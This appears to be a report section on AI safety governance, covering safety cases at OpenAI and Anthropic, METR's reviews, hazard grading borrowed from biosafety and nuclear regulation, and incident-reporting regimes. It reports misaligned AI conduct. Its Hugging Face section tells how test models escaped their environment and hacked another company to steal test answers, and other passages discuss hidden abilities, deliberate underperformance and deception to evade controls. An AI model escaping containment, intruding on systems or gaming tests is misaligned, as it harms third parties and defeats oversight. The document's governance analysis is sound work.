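Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think that AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the method. In older industries, engineers begin by identifying hazards. They assess and control each one, decide how much risk is acceptable, and keep the record up to date from the first design until the system's retirement. AI safety cases mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They also found a published template that uses test evidence as direct support for the claim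 that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence is sufficient.

The criticism is somewhat too broad. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a report on identifying risks, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the sketch also briefly discusses work across a system's life. But most of the literature did focus on release, which is too late for a model that can do damage during training.

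OpenAI has since moved this work earlier, to the training stage. On September 28, 2026, during an 11-day pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It now believes that companies should have structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

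According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, OpenAI's guidelines require the documents to cover the training meant to make the model behave well, the sealed environment it runs in, and live monitoring. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Someone other than the author checks the argument for flaws and writes a dissent that includes an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

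The written dissent directly addresses Leveson's criticism, and with individual vetoes, a worried head of safety does not have to win a vote. Other provisions apply after the case is approved. Auditors get enough access to check its claims, and OpenAI must have a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the argument. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when 卜 wrote.

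The dissent depends on staff feeling free to write it. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety employees whom OpenAI fired that autumn, had helped lead its safety-case program. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The three deny wrongdoing, and this is only their side of the dispute. Still, an employee who thinks they could be fired for criticism has a reason to write a mild dissent.

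OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, extends the approach to the rest of a model's life. It requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can cut off the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order.

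At least on paper, then, OpenAI no longer limits its safety work to the time of release. The criticism about hazard analysis holds up better. The September guidelines are described as starting from layers of protection, whereas an engineer following Feakins and colleagues would first list the hazards and then work out which protections each one needs. A safety case that begins with the training run also misses decisions made earlier, such as the choice of model design. Feakins and colleagues want managers to consider the danger of a new design before anyone builds it, and give the example of a model that performs better but whose written reasoning is harder to follow. Korbak and colleagues warn that frontier models are already becoming harder to monitor, and urge OpenAI not to pursue designs that make this worse.

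### How METR judged Anthropic's argument

Anthropic has gone further by publishing a complete argument, beginning with a trial run. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting against human wishes in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but "not fully negligible". They published the report with two reviews, one by Anthropic staff and the other by METR.

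Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a safety case in form. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, describes specific pathways to catastrophe and then defends eight claims. Two of these are that models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, unknown to Anthropic, is very unlikely. The argument depends heavily on these two claims, because Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. Another claim is that the analysis of threats is sufficient, which is the kind of claim that Feakins and colleagues found missing elsewhere. The claims in the section's outline use words such as "unlikely" and "low", and none is as precise as 10⁻⁷.

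The report also shows why a safety case needs regular checking. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a classifier, which screens for dangerous material, had left a gap in its protection against chemical and biological misuse for 11 months before the company noticed. Anthropic then revised its assessment of that risk.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than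 the public evidence suggested.

In Clymer's terms, METR accepted the argument from inability and was much less convinced by the arguments from control and trustworthiness. Inability is a fragile basis for safety because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. A reviewer who gave only a verdict on the overall risk would have agreed with Anthropic, and readers would not have learned that the agreement rested mostly on inability.

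The review was itself limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and they say that its feedback changed none of their conclusions. METR had already disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, where it found that the February edition did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low.

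METR received much more internal information for a later assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but could publish less of it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement for much of the argument. Cotra hoped public evidence would make that trust unnecessary.

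## Grading hazards and reporting incidents

A company has to decide how much protection a model needs before it can argue that the model's safeguards are sufficient, and later it has to notice when those safeguards fail. Older industries grade hazards to help with the first task and collect reports of accidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) to help with the second. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) covers both. It was published on October 27, a few days before the government hosted an international AI safety summit, so that readers could compare the safety policies the government had asked companies to release.

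The paper has nine areas:

- managing risk as models become more capable
- testing models, including by attacking them
- sharing information with governments and others
- security, including protection against theft of a model
- letting outsiders report vulnerabilities
- identifying AI-generated material
- research on AI risks
- preventing and monitoring misuse
- checking training data

Many leading companies had already committed to six of these in July 2023. None was compulsory, and the government described the paper as a "potential menu" for companies to choose from.

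The paper recommends that companies decide in advance which test results would trigger stronger safeguards. These results should be specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached them. A company should also set earlier warning levels so that it doesn't overshoot, assess the remaining risk once the safeguards are in place, and prepare to pause if the safeguards aren't ready. The government called the triggering results risk thresholds but tied them to dangerous abilities, so they work much like what companies now call capability thresholds.

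Vulnerability reporting lets outsiders tell a company about flaws, such as prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Under the paper's proposals, companies would have a clear way to receive these reports and a process for handling them. They would also tell governments about any incident in which an AI system, "deployed or not", causes or nearly causes substantial harm. An incident report could include the dates, the models and people involved, and how the company might have avoided the incident.

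The paper credits older industries only modestly. It compares vulnerability reporting to bug bounties, which software companies pay to people who find security flaws, and it compares reports about models to medicine leaflets and food labels. Its passage on capability thresholds names no source industry, although it suggests keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase from British safety law.

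### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

Anthropic was more open about what it had borrowed. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the four biosafety levels. The biosafety level a lab needs depends partly on the work it does. American guidelines allow staff to test blood samples for HIV at the second level but call for the third if they grow the virus in industrial volumes.

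Anthropic's first level was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. The second covered the language models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable, or offered too little beyond a search engine, to help an attacker much. A model would reach the third if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or had a limited ability to act autonomously. Anthropic left the fourth to be defined later. It promised to test models regularly during training and to pause if their abilities advanced faster than its safeguards.

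The levels have since lost much of this role. In October 2024 Anthropic redefined them as sets of safeguards, with separate capability thresholds that determined when each was needed. It first applied the third level in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Version 3 of the policy, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful competitors carried on. That version kept the levels mainly as names for existing safeguards, and Anthropic relied more on published goals and regular risk reports.

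Anthropic borrowed biosafety's grading without the outside authority that enforces it. In biosafety, funders and regulators expect every laboratory to meet the same standard, so a laboratory normally cannot lower its containment just because a rival has. This shared standard removes much of the competitive pressure that Anthropic described.

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, criticized such policies soon after the first one appeared. In October 2023 it argued that Anthropic had skipped the basic step of saying how much risk it would accept. The policy matched abilities to safeguards but gave no likelihood or severity for any remaining harm, so nobody could tell whether the safeguards were strong enough. SaferAI also found the levels too vague and worried that the word "responsible" would reassure policymakers too much.

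Paul Christiano, who founded the organization that came up with the idea of these policies, defended them that month. He thought that publishing a policy let outsiders judge whether it was adequate and press for improvements, and made effective regulation more likely. He also granted that even very good policies would leave substantial risk. His defense is reasonable but incomplete. SaferAI's main point still holds, because outsiders cannot judge whether a policy is adequate without knowing roughly what it is meant to achieve. Supplying a number is also hard, for the same reasons that numerical risk thresholds are hard to verify.

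### Measuring a hazard after creating it

Biosafety staff usually know which organism they will receive and can prepare the room before it arrives. An AI company can forecast a model's abilities, but it can measure them only once training has produced them. By then, someone could steal the model, or it could do damage during testing.

Biologists sometimes face the same problem. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had added a gene to mousepox, hoping to make mice infertile, and had unexpectedly created a virus that killed even many vaccinated mice. Researchers who modify a virus therefore have to consider what it might become as well as what it was at the start. AI training resembles this kind of work more closely than it resembles work with a familiar microbe ordered from a catalogue.

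Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. If a model completes a dangerous task in 1 percent of attempts, a test with ten attempts will record no successes about 90 percent of the time, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. A user who makes 500 attempts has a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993. If the user can recognize the successful attempt, a company that saw no successes in its test will have underestimated the risk. More attempts would reduce this error, but they wouldn't correct for poor prompts or a model that deliberately underperforms.

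Companies can put safeguards in place before tests show that they are necessary, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Hospital laboratories do something similar when they treat every blood sample as potentially infectious. A company that does this will sometimes restrict a harmless model, which its competitors may not be willing to do.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American proposal from November 2026, would have the government define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies would do this work. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

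The proposal takes the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories as one model and biosafety levels as the other. The nuclear categories show how much easier grading is when the hazard comes from a quantity of material. For the two lower categories, staff divide the amount of each radioactive substance in a facility, *q*, by a published threshold for that substance, *T*, and add the results:

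*q*₁/*T*₁ + *q*₂/*T*₂ + … ≥ 1.

If the total reaches one, the facility belongs in the category. Planners can calculate the total before they build anything. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used in training, which a company also knows in advance. But computation measures the size of the effort and is only a rough guide to what the model can do. It could be used to set a provisional grade, which tests would then raise or lower.

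The proposal would also place federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards while a model was in development. This would address the delay in measuring a hazard better than the grades would, because examiners could raise concerns before training finished. Senator Mark Kelly called for "independent examiners in these companies" that same month (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*).

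### How pilots and reactor operators learn from near misses

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but it had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

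Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began funding a confidential reporting system for near misses. NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA staff remove names before they share a report. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

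The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticize the FAA's rules and certification decisions. The board can only recommend changes, and courts may not use its conclusions about the cause of an accident in lawsuits for damages. These limits make it easier to separate learning from blame, although companies can still be sued on other evidence.

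Nuclear regulators also use near misses to estimate risk. When something goes wrong at an American reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can calculate the chance that further equipment failures or human errors would have led to core damage. It counts the event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million. Ten events in a year, each with a one in 1,000 chance, would suggest a yearly risk of about 1 percent, even if no reactor was damaged. An AI regulator could collect reports of similar events but could not yet do the calculation with much confidence, because nobody has a good model of how an AI incident turns into a catastrophe.

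Reactor operators inspect one another as well. American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The reports are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with their peers', and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. After the Chernobyl disaster, operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989. Membership does not guarantee safety, as the owner of Fukushima Daiichi was a member.

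In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained that INPO had influence because every utility knew another serious accident, at any plant, could turn the public against all of them. American law also makes them share the financial risk, since each operator must contribute more than $150 million per reactor if damages from an accident anywhere in the country exceed the responsible plant's own insurance. The utilities also faced pressure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the utility's board, and senior executives left.

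Peer pressure was much less effective in the American chemical industry, which started its Responsible Care program after the Bhopal disaster. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. At the time, the program had no independent inspections and no real penalties for members who ignored its rules.

AI companies share some reputational risk. According to Mills, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on all advanced AI development after reports in November 2026 that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their most powerful models could not be safely released. A pause would affect careful and careless companies alike. But American utilities mostly had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, while AI companies compete for customers. An AI company can gain customers when a rival is embarrassed,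 and it may give away valuable secrets if it lets the rival's engineers in. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, which is useful but much more limited than letting competitors grade one another.

AI companies also face weaker regulation. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not published it. European regulators have more formal power but only recently became able to enforce their rules. For now, an AI version of INPO would probably resemble Responsible Care more than the original INPO.

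### What companies must report

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a legal duty to report incidents instead. He draws on American rules for nuclear reactors, aviation and dangerous biological research. He groups these fields with frontier AI because the worst accident in each could kill thousands of people within months. That risk shows why governments might want reports, but whether reporting works depends more on whether companies notice incidents and whether the lessons apply elsewhere.

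His regime has three stages. Before releasing a frontier model, a company writes a "national security case", a safety case about threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Any event that weakens a claim in that case is an incident. The company must report it immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest, to a government agency that can coordinate an emergency response. The agency then investigates the cause, with extensive access to the model and documents, and can require every relevant company to improve its safeguards, much as aviation regulators can with a faulty aircraft type.

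This definition would cover near misses, since evidence can undermine a claim before anyone gets hurt. If a company claims that its model cannot help a novice exploit a security flaw, it would have to report even one demonstration that the model can. But the company also writes the claims, so it could keep them vague to reduce what it must report. The agency would need to reject cases with vague claims at the outset.

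California and the EU already require some reports. California does so under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice apply to companies that have signed it.

| | What to report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model); harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
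| EU | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and, under the Code, serious cybersecurity breaches | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Ortega's proposal | Any event that weakens a claim in the national security case | A government agency | Immediately, within 24 hours at most |

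California's law mostly requires incident reports only after someone has been hurt. Its provision on deception is an exception, but it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. In its 2023 paper, by contrast, the UK asked for reports of anything that came close to substantial harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, offers one explanation for California's narrow duties. It concluded that the most demanding state bills had failed, while those closer to existing industry practice became law.

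The details still matter because a state agency can interpret a vague term broadly or narrowly. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The FRONTIER Act, which was still a bill in Congress as of July 2026, would require critical safety incidents to be reported to a federal under secretary. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to *frontier act section by section* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026).

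### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows what these systems might catch. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to test the full hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it used only internally. The models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that they were trying to steal the answers to the test.

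OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes warning signs before the intrusion. Agents had communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May, and their activity caused an outage in OpenAI's internal systems in early July, before the intrusion later that month. On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI said publicly on July 21 that the models were its own. Until then, other companies reading Hugging Face's announcement could not know that the attack had come from a safety test, or that they should check their own tests for the same problem.

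The events in May resemble the United crew's escape near Dulles. With a confidential reporting system, an OpenAI engineer could have described them to a neutral body, which could have warned other laboratories without naming the company. This would have been harder than it looks in hindsight, because engineers see many odd results, and whoever received the reports would have had to recognize that agents talking to one another mattered more than the rest.

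It is unclear whether existing law would have required OpenAI to report the incident. Nobody died or suffered physical injury, so in California a duty to report would have depended mainly on the provision about deception. OpenAI could have argued that its models had not deceived it in the legal sense, or that the incident did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU Code is a better fit because it covers cybersecurity breaches. Its five-day deadline starts when a company learns that its model was involved, so a company that is slow to trace an attack to its own model gets longer to report. But the AI Act regulates models on the EU market, and it is less clear whether it applies to a model that a company uses only internally. Ortega's regime has a similar gap because it covers models after public release, although he notes that companies could also write national security cases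 for internal use.

Hugging Face investigated the breach of its systems, and OpenAI investigated its own models. OpenAI published a good deal, and Muncaster (2026) reported on the company's findings in late August in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first saw the incident mainly as a security problem but later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The distinction affects the remedy, because better security can contain such a model but does not remove its tendency to cheat.

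OpenAI deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but it also decided which evidence outsiders would see. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations told Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models (ARI, 2026). They wanted mandatory independent audits because companies choose what to reveal when disclosure is voluntary.

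The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government created in 2022 on the model of the aviation accident board, could have led an outside investigation. It examined major security failures and published its findings, but it was less independent than the aviation board because it could not compel companies to hand over evidence and some of its members worked in the industry. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all of its members in January 2025, a year and a half before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.
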